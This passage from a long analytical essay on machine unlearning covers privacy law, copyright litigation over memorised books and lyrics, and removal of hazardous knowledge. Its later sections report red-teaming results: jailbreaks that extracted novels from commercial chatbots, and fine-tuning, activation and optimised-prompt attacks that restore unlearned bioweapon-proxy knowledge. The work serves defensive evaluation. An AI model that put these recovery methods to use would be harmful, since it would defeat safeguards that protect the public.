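Whiteout may also reveal who asked for protection. Most of the treated models' answers matched the chosen false value exactly. A friend who knows the real birthday, or anyone who saved the old model's answer, could notice the change and guess the reason. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test an attacker who compares the model before and after treatment.

The approach is also hard to extend to medical records. A false birthday does little harm, but a false diagnosis could make the patient lose a job or mislead a doctor. The EDPB notes that people may extract inaccurate personal data from a model, and the CNIL gives harmful inaccuracies as a reason someone might object. A company that invents a diagnosis for a patient might give her a new reason to complain. Whiteout also does not address data that the company had no right to use.

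### Which attacker a developer has to resist

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to assume adversarial recovery. If the developer publishes the weights, the model has to resist known attacks that people with the weights could carry out at a reasonable cost. If the developer hosts the model, the model has to resist determined prompters, and also thieves and employees unless they are unlikely to get access. In neither case does it have to resist someone with unlimited time and money. An authority can find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if it acted in good faith, when the developer's records don't allow the authority to confirm that the measures worked.

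A developer who accepts that its model contains personal data remains subject to the GDPR but faces a looser requirement, because it can weigh protection against cost. If the patient asks the developer to erase her data, it can argue that retraining would cost too much and offer a filter instead. The strictest threat model in this area of law therefore applies to developers who want to escape the GDPR. The CNIL's condition that nobody can circumvent the filter narrows the gap between the two groups, if authorities enforce it.

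Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL says how small a probability must be to count as insignificant, or how high a recovery cost must be. Their lists of attacks don't mention relearning or comparing two versions of a model, but the lists are open-ended, so an authority could demand tests for both, and it could treat an old copy of the model as additional information available to an attacker. It is also unclear whether the developer must hide that someone asked for deletion, as deletion-compliance would require. The CNIL raises this only for blacklists.

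The anonymity test also covers only people whose data the developer used for training. If a model retrained without the patient's records still guesses her diagnosis, she might have a claim about the answer itself, but the company would have none of her records left to remove from the model.

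## What copyright requires

Shankar and colleagues hold that suppression is enough for copyrighted text. If they are right, a developer can satisfy a novelist by keeping the model from reproducing her text in ordinary use, which costs far less than retraining. Whether they are right depends on which act infringes her copyright.

### Copying, storing and showing

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) separates three questions in the lawsuits over language models: whether a developer may train on copyrighted works without permission, whether the trained model is itself a copy of those works, and whether its outputs are copies.

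If training on the novel was unlawful, the infringement happened before the model answered anyone. To win, the novelist needs to know which files the developer copied and where it got them, but she doesn't need to recover any text from the model. If a court orders the developer to remove the book's influence, she also has to check that it obeyed, as the patient does, and a filter doesn't help her.

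If the model itself is a copy, the relevant observer is someone who holds the weights. Cooper and colleagues think a copy inside a model could matter legally even if nobody could practically extract it. On that reading, making the text hard to recover is no defence, and the developer would have to remove it.

The claim about ordinary use applies only to the outputs. Even for outputs, a court has to decide how much effort a person can put into obtaining the text before the copy counts as that person's act rather than the developer's.

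The same experiment can therefore be strong evidence that the weights encode a work but weak evidence that readers are getting it for free. If the novelist's lawyer gets a chapter only after 5,000 prompts, the weights almost certainly encode the chapter, but few readers are likely to be getting it that way.

### American rulings on training

In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. It depends partly on whether the use is transformative (gives the material a new purpose or meaning) and partly on how much the use harms the market for the original.

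In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. He assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the books, but this didn't change the result because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic used software to filter out such text. He said the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement, which received preliminary approval in September 2025, didn't require Anthropic to change any model and left claims about outputs open.

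Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after the *Bartz* decision. Experts had obtained no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with adversarial prompts. But he thought the authors had made the wrong arguments. He believed that market dilution, in which large numbers of machine-written books compete with the originals, could often defeat a fair use defence.

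*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither group of authors had shown that a model would reproduce substantial parts of their books. The two rulings are therefore weak precedents for cases where a model does. They also show that suppression can help a developer defend its training, at least in the United States, because both judges took the lack of copied output into account.

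### The dispute over effort

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing about a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had made tens of thousands of attempts with deceptive prompts, and called this hacking. The *Times* answered that it had only given the model the openings of its own articles. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main claims proceed, including one that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. OpenAI has since argued that the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* rules out that claim (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*). If OpenAI wins this point, it will matter more whether the law treats the company or the user as making the copy.

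PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October 2026 brief in which OpenAI also gives a figure for ordinary use. OpenAI says that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates.

This is good evidence that most users never see a copied article, but much weaker evidence about users who ask for one. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned the text of a publisher's article, the sample would contain 2,000 such conversations, and 24 copies would be 1.2% of them. The count also depends on how long a passage must be to qualify and on whether the sample is complete. Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that in August 2026 OpenAI was opposing sanctions that could bar it from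 relying on the sample. The company denied breaking an order to preserve evidence.

The court hasn't yet decided how much effort is too much. On 2 November 2026, the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the parties avoided the question for a time. Music publishers had sued because Claude reproduced song lyrics. Under an agreement the judge approved in January 2025, Anthropic had to keep its existing guardrails, apply them to new models, and investigate and respond if the publishers reported that the guardrails had failed. The agreement works like an output policy with a complaints procedure. It left the dispute over training open, and in March 2025 the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training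 on the lyrics while the case continued.

### Munich and London on whether a model is a copy

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week in November 2025. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was itself a reproduction. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI had appealed by January 2026.

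In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced them. Getty still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim because the weights didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal.

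The judges applied different laws, but they also had different evidence. In Munich, the model reproduced the song lyrics, which would be hard to explain if the words were not in the weights. In London, the judge accepted that the model had learned from the photographs without storing them. Both rulings could be right about the works they considered, since a model can memorise a famous song and almost nothing of an ordinary photograph.

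The two rulings set different requirements for unlearning. Under the London ruling, blocking the prompts was enough to end the dispute over outputs, and the weights needed no change. Under the Munich ruling, even a perfect filter would leave one of the two infringements in place, because the lyrics would still be in the model.

### A passage that appears once in 1,000 tries

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a memorised passage on one attempt and something else on the next. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues prompt a model with the first 50 of 100 consecutive tokens from a book and calculate the probability that it produces exactly the other 50. This extraction probability, p, is the product of those 50 tokens' individual probabilities.

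They count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000. To reach that threshold, the model has to give the right tokens an average probability of about 87%, since 0.87 to the 50th power is about 0.001. As a check, they tested Llama models on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. A probability of one in 1,000 is therefore very strong evidence that the model memorised the passage.

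A user may still be unlikely to see the passage. By the earlier leak-rate calculation, entering the right prompt 10 times gives about a 1% chance of seeing it, and entering it 1,000 times gives a 63% chance. Someone who doesn't own the book also can't tell which of the 1,000 answers is the real text. Copying a whole novel this way would be impractical, because a book of 100,000 tokens contains 1,000 of these 100-token stretches and would take about a million tries. The person would also already need half of the book for the prompts.

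If a million people each enter that prompt once, about 1,000 of them receive the passage. The developer's service can therefore make many copies even though any one user is very unlikely to receive one.

Someone who holds the weights can calculate p in a single pass through the model, without generating any answers. They can also use beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Cooper and colleagues note that beam search can often produce a nearly exact version of such a passage in one attempt. If the developer releases the weights, recovering the passage may therefore take one try instead of about 1,000.

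### How much of a book a model holds

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They chose half the books at random and the rest deliberately, including famous titles and works by authors who had sued Meta. They moved the 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time and recorded how much of the text lay in passages each model could complete. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

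| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

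Averages hide this variation. A developer could truthfully call memorisation rare in Llama 3.1 70B, which could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but the model had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel and of *1984*. Memorisation also depends on developers' choices. The same model had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%.

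These figures are lower limits, because longer prompts can extract more text. Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

The researchers also tried to generate the whole Harry Potter novel, rather than just complete short passages. They started Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and then gave it only its own output and the chapter headings. Using beam search, the model produced a nearly exact copy of the novel, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

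The results would undermine a developer's argument in court that its model contains only statistical patterns, as well as authors' argument that it contains all of their books. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a class action is poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because each author would need evidence about a particular book in a particular model.

### Books from hosted services

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether guardrails prevent the same thing in commercial chatbots. In August and September 2025 they gave four models the opening words of a book and asked for an exact continuation. If a model complied, they repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words, which makes a coincidental match very unlikely. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

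| Model | Jailbreak attempts before it complied | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well, and would probably recover much less of a more obscure novel. As expected, the method failed at the first step for all four models on a novel published in July 2025, after they were trained.

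GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they got more of the text. The refusal had therefore hidden some of the text the model had memorized, as in the poem example.

The results for Gemini and Grok are the strongest evidence against the claim that developers had already solved the problem for ordinary users. Few people ask a chatbot to recite a novel, but those who asked Gemini or Grok wouldn't have needed a jailbreak. It took 5,179 altered prompts to get GPT-4.1 to start reciting, which would be hard to call ordinary use. All four models are now old, and their developers may have improved the guardrails. When Ahmed and colleagues checked in December 2025, three months after warning the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems.

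### "Who's Harry Potter?"

Eldan and Russinovich, two Microsoft researchers, made the best-known early attempt to remove a book from a language model in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They first trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the novels. Words that became more likely in this "reinforced" copy were probably specific to the books. For each possible next token, they then calculated a generic score,

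v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_original),

where v is the score that a model gives the token and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 8 and "two" at 7 as the next word after "Harry's best friends are", and the reinforced copy scores them at 10 and 6. With α = 1, "Ron" falls to 6 while "two" stays at 7, so the generic answer no longer names Ron. Eldan and Russinovich also replaced names from the books with ordinary ones, then fine-tuned the original model on the generic answers. This took about an hour on one graphics processor. The resulting model rarely showed any familiarity with the books on their own tests, and they released it so that others could try to break it.

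Others soon did. Lynch and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model answered questions on the books about as well as the original, and that its internal activations still represented the facts. The model had also lost knowledge of related subjects. The "Quaffle" answer that Alkhatib and colleagues obtained from such a model is a similar failure.

The experiment was also a weak test of copyright compliance, because Eldan and Russinovich mostly measured whether the model knew about Harry's world. Copyright protects an author's expression, not the bare fact that Harry has a friend called Ron. Their model had only 7 billion parameters, and Cooper and colleagues found that smaller models generally memorise less text, so it may have memorised few long passages to begin with. The method was an important demonstration that developers could change what a model says about a subject within an hour,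 but it is poor evidence that they can remove a book from a model that has memorised it.

### Similar works with different words

Preventing regurgitation would not prevent all infringing outputs. Under US law, a copy can infringe if it is substantially similar to the original's protected expression, even if the wording differs. A Spanish translation of the novel might not share eight consecutive words with the English text, so a filter that looks for eight-word matches could miss it.

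Ahmed and colleagues found a case of this kind when they gave GPT-4.1 the opening of *A Game of Thrones*. By their measure of verbatim copying, it reproduced 0% of the book. But its continuation had the same characters and setting, with the same pale attackers surrounding the young lord in a dark wood. All four models often wrote text like this. The researchers didn't measure how often or assess whether any of it would infringe, so the example shows only that a score of zero for verbatim copying can't settle whether a model's output infringes.

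Verbatim overlap can also overstate how much a model has copied from a book. Phi-4, a model that wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but those passages were quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, and they also appear widely online.

A developer could widen the filter to catch paraphrases, but Bogen and colleagues warn that it would then block lawful material too. To stop a model from drawing anything close to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to suppress other cartoon mice. Parody and criticism may be fair use, but that can depend on what the user does with the output, which a filter can't detect.

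Retraining isn't a clear test either. A developer accused of copying might retrain the model without the novelist's book and show that it still produces a similar story. Bogen and colleagues say this doesn't rule out her book as the cause, because the remaining data may contain other copies of it or works derived from it, as happened with CommonCanvas and Mickey Mouse. If the retrained model writes a different story, that doesn't prove copying, since two models trained on the same data can also give different answers.

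### What rights holders and developers argue

Besides regurgitation, the publishers in the *Times* case complain that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles to build commercial products without paying for them. There is already a market for such rights, since both companies, along with Google, Meta and Amazon, have signed licensing deals with other publishers. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes internal messages from the case in which the head of ChatGPT called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive". Microsoft found that users clicked through to the websites of the *Times* and the *Daily News* 83% to 93% less often from its chatbot than from its search engine. The publishers also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up articles to answer a question, according to the summary of their brief in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny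 OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They deny ever giving an implied licence. A filter would let the developers keep everything they gained from the articles and hide the best evidence that the models had copied them.

The developers argue that training has a different purpose from reading. A model learns how language works and what is true about the world, and copyright doesn't protect facts. OpenAI says that it didn't bypass paywalls, that it filtered out the publishers' websites, and that the publishers confuse training with ChatGPT's separate web-browsing feature. The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that the public benefits of training far outweigh the harm to competition, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). The developers can also point out that verbatim copies are rare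 and that someone who works hard to extract one is misusing the product. Cooper and colleagues partly agree. They think a person who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts should bear some of the responsibility, and that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

If OpenAI's figure holds up, the developers have the stronger argument about copies in ordinary use. But that figure doesn't resolve the complaint about lost readers. A chatbot can replace a visit to a newspaper's website without repeating a sentence from it, so suppressing regurgitation would not bring those readers back. Whether such a loss counts against fair use is close to the question of market dilution, on which Alsup and Chhabria disagreed. If it does, developers will need licences or have to train without the articles, and unlearning tests for regurgitation will have little bearing on the result.

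### Hosted models and released weights

Suppression works best for a company that hosts its own model, because it can check each answer, add a rule when a publisher complains, and keep the weights private. If courts accept reasonable efforts, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, a company that took sensible precautions wouldn't face massive penalties because some text got through. The agreement in *Concord* and the end of Getty's claim over outputs are consistent with that standard. Under it, the developer has to protect against ordinary use, direct requests for a text, and known jailbreaks that take little effort. It probably doesn't have to block every lawyer who tries 5,000 prompts. If the Munich ruling survives, however, hosting the model won't excuse a developer in Germany whose weights contain the lyrics.

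A developer that releases the weights can't rely on suppression in this way. Users can run the model without its filters. In the earlier experiments on the Harry Potter novels, rounding or fine-tuning the weights also brought back suppressed passages.

Releasing the weights may itself be an infringement. If a model is a copy of the books it has memorised, everyone who downloads it receives a copy. Cooper and colleagues cautiously assume that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. American courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is a copy, but they haven't yet had to consider evidence like the complete Harry Potter novel.

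Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, and suggest that legislators could protect developers from crushing liability. They wouldn't protect every developer, because some training choices, such as including many duplicates of the same book, are known to increase memorisation. Until the law is clearer, a developer that plans to release a model has good reason to assume adversarial recovery by someone with the weights. It can test for memorised books and retrain if necessary before release, while it still controls every copy.

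## What removing hazardous knowledge requires

Unlearning hazardous knowledge has to assume adversarial recovery from the start. The public health agency presumes that somebody wants to cause mass harm, and such a person is unlikely to give up after one refusal. How much access that attacker has and how much they can spend remain open questions. A patient may want a company to delete her records even if nobody will ever look for them, and a novelist may object to copies that readers come across by accident, but a biology student who happens to read how to make a pathogen more dangerous does no harm unless the student means to use it.

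### A capability instead of a list of files

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* for using unlearning against misuse. A chatbot could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, or help someone overcome obstacles to building a biological weapon. Developers mostly train their models to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks can get around this training. If the developer removes the knowledge, a successful jailbreak gains the attacker nothing. Li, Pan and colleagues had in mind a company that hosts its own model and can unlearn the knowledge before the public uses it.

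Like the agency, that company has no exact forget set. The papers it can collect about dangerous viruses are only samples, and the method has to generalise from them to the whole subject.

Li, Pan and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. In biology, the lowest is textbook material, which the model should keep. The middle level is expert virology. The highest is instructions for making a weapon, which they didn't want to publish even in a test. They aim unlearning at the middle level and expect this to remove much of the highest level too, because making a weapon requires that expertise.

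Vaccine researchers also need some hazardous knowledge. The overlap between legitimate and harmful uses is even greater in cybersecurity, because network defenders study the same techniques as attackers. Li, Pan and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure that the safety gain would outweigh the damage to the model.

### What a WMDP score measures

The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it.

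The experts also set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li, Pan and colleagues used these to check the proxy, and found that two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that the public test tracks knowledge of more dangerous facts, but weaker evidence that it tracks how much practical help a model can give, because the private questions had the same format and none tested whether a model can work out why an experiment failed.

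Li, Pan and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. But they think a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

Researchers still use the test in much the same way. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) measures unlearning by how accurately Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023, answers the biology and cybersecurity questions, and combines the two scores into one.

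### How RMU lowers the score

The method that Li, Pan and colleagues published with the test is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which scrambles a model's activations as described earlier. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give its training loss. Let h(x) be the activations that a text x produces at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) the activations it produced there in the original model. Let u be a random direction, fixed before training, and let c set its size. The loss is

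average of |h(x) − c·u|² over the forget set + α × average of |h(x) − h₀(x)|² over retained text,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part pushes the activations for every hazardous text towards the same random point. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were. After training, questions about two different viruses reach the later layers as nearly the same meaningless numbers. The later layers can't tell what the user asked, so the model picks a letter more or less at random, or writes gibberish.

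Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested a version of Zephyr-7B that its developers had unlearned with RMU. Unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. This was still slightly better than chance, since random guessing would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

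A score near chance shows that the model can't use its knowledge when asked in the ordinary way, but the knowledge may still be there. RMU changed only three of the model's 32 layers, so anything stored in the other 29 remained.

The method can also remove too much. One version of the WMDP paper calls the method CUT and defines it somewhat differently. In that version, the model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the agency did not want to remove.

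### What someone with the weights can recover

Łucki and colleagues use a strict standard, under which unlearning fails if anyone can find even one way to restore much of the accuracy, either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on data that carries little or no information about the forgotten subject. They assume an attacker who has the weights of the unlearned model and, for some attacks, those of the original model too. This goes beyond what was promised by RMU's designers, who had assumed an attacker with only black-box access and had already reported that fine-tuning on the forget set could undo the method.

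The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for RMU, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and a model that Łucki and colleagues trained to prefer refusals. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Attempt | What the attacker needs | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Queries | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from earlier layers | Activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
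| Optimised text before each question | Weights to find it, 6 questions | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing selected weights | Weights, samples of hazardous text | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on general biology | Weights, 10 examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | Weights, 5 examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Cancelling the effect in the activations | Weights of both models | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

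RMU was the hardest of the three to read from earlier layers and the easiest to undo by every other method. Training on ten examples of general biology recovered 92% of the accuracy RMU had removed, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely. NPO held up best, but it also damaged the model more, lowering its MMLU score to 52.1%. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge much as ordinary safety training does.

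Two details reduce the practical threat somewhat. Cancelling RMU's effect in the activations worked less well without the original model, reaching about 53% to 55% instead of 64.7%. Also, a model that can again answer multiple-choice questions correctly isn't always useful to an attacker. Some of the optimised texts restored the RMU model's ability to hold a conversation, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that worked best on the multiple-choice test didn't necessarily restore this ability.

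The success of the attack with optimised text also depended on how the tester designed it. RMU's designers had tried a standard automated search for such a text and failed. Łucki and colleagues succeeded after changing the search's objective to account for how RMU works. A developer who tests only with attacks designed for other defences may therefore conclude that a defence is strong when the attacks were poorly suited to it.

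### When unrelated data restores the knowledge

The most striking result is that fine-tuning on ten examples, which Łucki and colleagues call unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, brings that knowledge back. Dang and colleagues appear to contradict this, reporting that fine-tuning on irrelevant data fails to restore it.

They mean different data. The ten examples came from WMDP's retain set, a collection of general biology papers. Its makers had excluded the hazardous papers and used keywords to filter out the test's topics. Dang and colleagues used the same collection but call it "forget-relevant", and they also found that a few examples from it fully restored the knowledge. Wikipedia articles, which they call "forget-irrelevant", failed to restore it.

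The models also differed. Dang and colleagues attacked models they had made with two methods related to RMU, one of which adds a fixed direction to the original activations instead of replacing them. Their result for Wikipedia may therefore not hold for RMU itself. It does fit Fan and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that fine-tuning on mathematics problems hardly changed an RMU model but restored much of what NPO had suppressed.

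The model can't have learned the answers from the general biology papers. After training on ten extracts of at most 1,024 tokens each, it answered about 400 more questions correctly, a rise in accuracy of 31.7 points. To teach it those answers, the extracts would have had to contain about 400 answers on topics that the collection's makers deliberately left out.

Another of Dang and colleagues' results helps explain why fine-tuning on some data restores unlearned knowledge. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, using one random direction for both, which reduced the biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%. Fine-tuning on five texts about cybersecurity then raised it to 58.1%. Those texts contain even less about viruses than a general biology paper does, but unlearning had disturbed the model's activations for both cybersecurity and hazardous biology. Training the model to write normally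 about one probably removes the disturbance for the other. Unlearning never disturbed the activations for Wikipedia articles, so training on them doesn't push the model to change.

If this explanation is right, a tester choosing data has to consider whether the text sets off the suppression, not just its subject. A tester who tried only Wikipedia would wrongly pass these models.

Some of Dang and colleagues' other models seemed more robust. When the researchers replaced the random direction with one associated with refusal, the five cybersecurity texts left the biology score at 28.1%. But cancelling the effect in the activations raised the same model's score to 62.6%, so the knowledge was still there.

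### Testing by tampering

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods under the same conditions. They used each method to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then tried five prompt-based attacks and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples.

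The table shows five of the eight methods. The first three columns give accuracy on the biology questions, and the last gives a score out of 10 for the quality of the model's conversation.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
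| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting looks excellent when tested only with prompts, which recovered two percentage points, but tampering recovered 40. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

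Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers, in some cases from the forget set, and did not compare the results with a model that had never learned the material, so some of the gain could be new learning. But one training step is unlikely to teach a model a quarter of the test, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably already in the weights. All the models they tested were versions of one small Llama model, and other models may behave differently.

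The results also matter to companies that never release their weights. A prompt attack gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because a better prompt may exist. Che and colleagues found that the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. This held for 60 of 65 when they used secret prompt attacks from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A company can therefore fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown jailbreak might recover.

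*TamperBench* (2026) collects such attacks into one toolkit, along with defences and a standard way to score them. It includes fine-tuning by both well-meaning customers and attackers, and it measures how useful the model still is after tampering. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences in recent years and mostly used their own tests, so a shared benchmark should make it harder to report only the attacks that failed.

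### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

TAR is the only method in the table that withstood tampering. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack recovers less hazardous knowledge.

Che and colleagues calculate a score that takes account of the damage:

(fall in hazardous accuracy − fall in usefulness) / (original hazardous accuracy − chance).

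A score of 1 would mean that the model only guesses on the hazardous questions and is as useful as before. TAR lowered hazardous accuracy by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also lowered the usefulness score by 0.38, leaving a net gain of 0.04. Lowering accuracy from the original 0.70 to the chance level of 0.25 with no loss of usefulness would have gained 0.45, so TAR scores 0.04 / 0.45, or about 0.09. Representation rerouting scores 0.96. The TAR model often struggled to write fluently, so its resistance is worth little. A developer could also make a model resistant by damaging its general abilities.

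The damage may come partly from how Che and colleagues applied TAR, and a better version could cause less. But Łucki and colleagues note that TAR stops some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others, and Che and colleagues cite similar findings by Qi and colleagues about defences designed to resist tampering. An attacker can choose a kind of fine-tuning the developer didn't simulate.

### Distilling and filtering

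Two other remedies avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by starting from weights that never held it, or held less of it.

The first is distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use an unlearned model as the teacher and give the student random starting weights. The teacher's weights may still contain hazardous knowledge, but its outputs don't show it, so the student has little opportunity to learn it.

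They also tried an ideal form of unlearning, in which they trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data. A little fine-tuning still brought the ability back, which confirms the earlier worry about comparing models only by their behaviour.

Distilling into a completely new model takes much more computation than ordinary unlearning, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to the unlearned model's weights and distilling into the damaged copy. More noise makes the knowledge harder to recover but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. That comparison comes from small language and arithmetic tasks. The method also improved results on WMDP, but a developer of a large model would still need nearly as much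 computation as training it again.

The second remedy is to filter the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biological-threat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

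This is far more than the 16 steps that were enough against the methods in Che and colleagues' comparison, though the ratio isn't exact because the models and the amount of text per step differ. The attacker's task is also different. Fine-tuning an RMU model mostly uncovers knowledge the model still has, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model has to collect hazardous text and train the model on it. A filtered model is in effect the never-trained control described earlier, so removal alone can't make recovery any harder than it is for a filtered model.

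Filtering training data can't help with a model that has already been trained, and it doesn't stop users from supplying the information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use hazardous facts placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool, a weakness that *UnUnlearning* predicted. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore need filters on what it retrieves, even if its weights contain nothing dangerous. Filtering training data also becomes less effective as models get better at inferring the missing facts from ordinary science.

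### Hosted models, fine-tuning services and released weights

A company that hosts its model can combine unlearning with filters, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Unlearning then serves as a second defence if a jailbreak gets past the filters. It has to withstand determined prompters, including people who optimise a prompt on a similar open model and then try it on this one. The company also has to protect the weights from theft.

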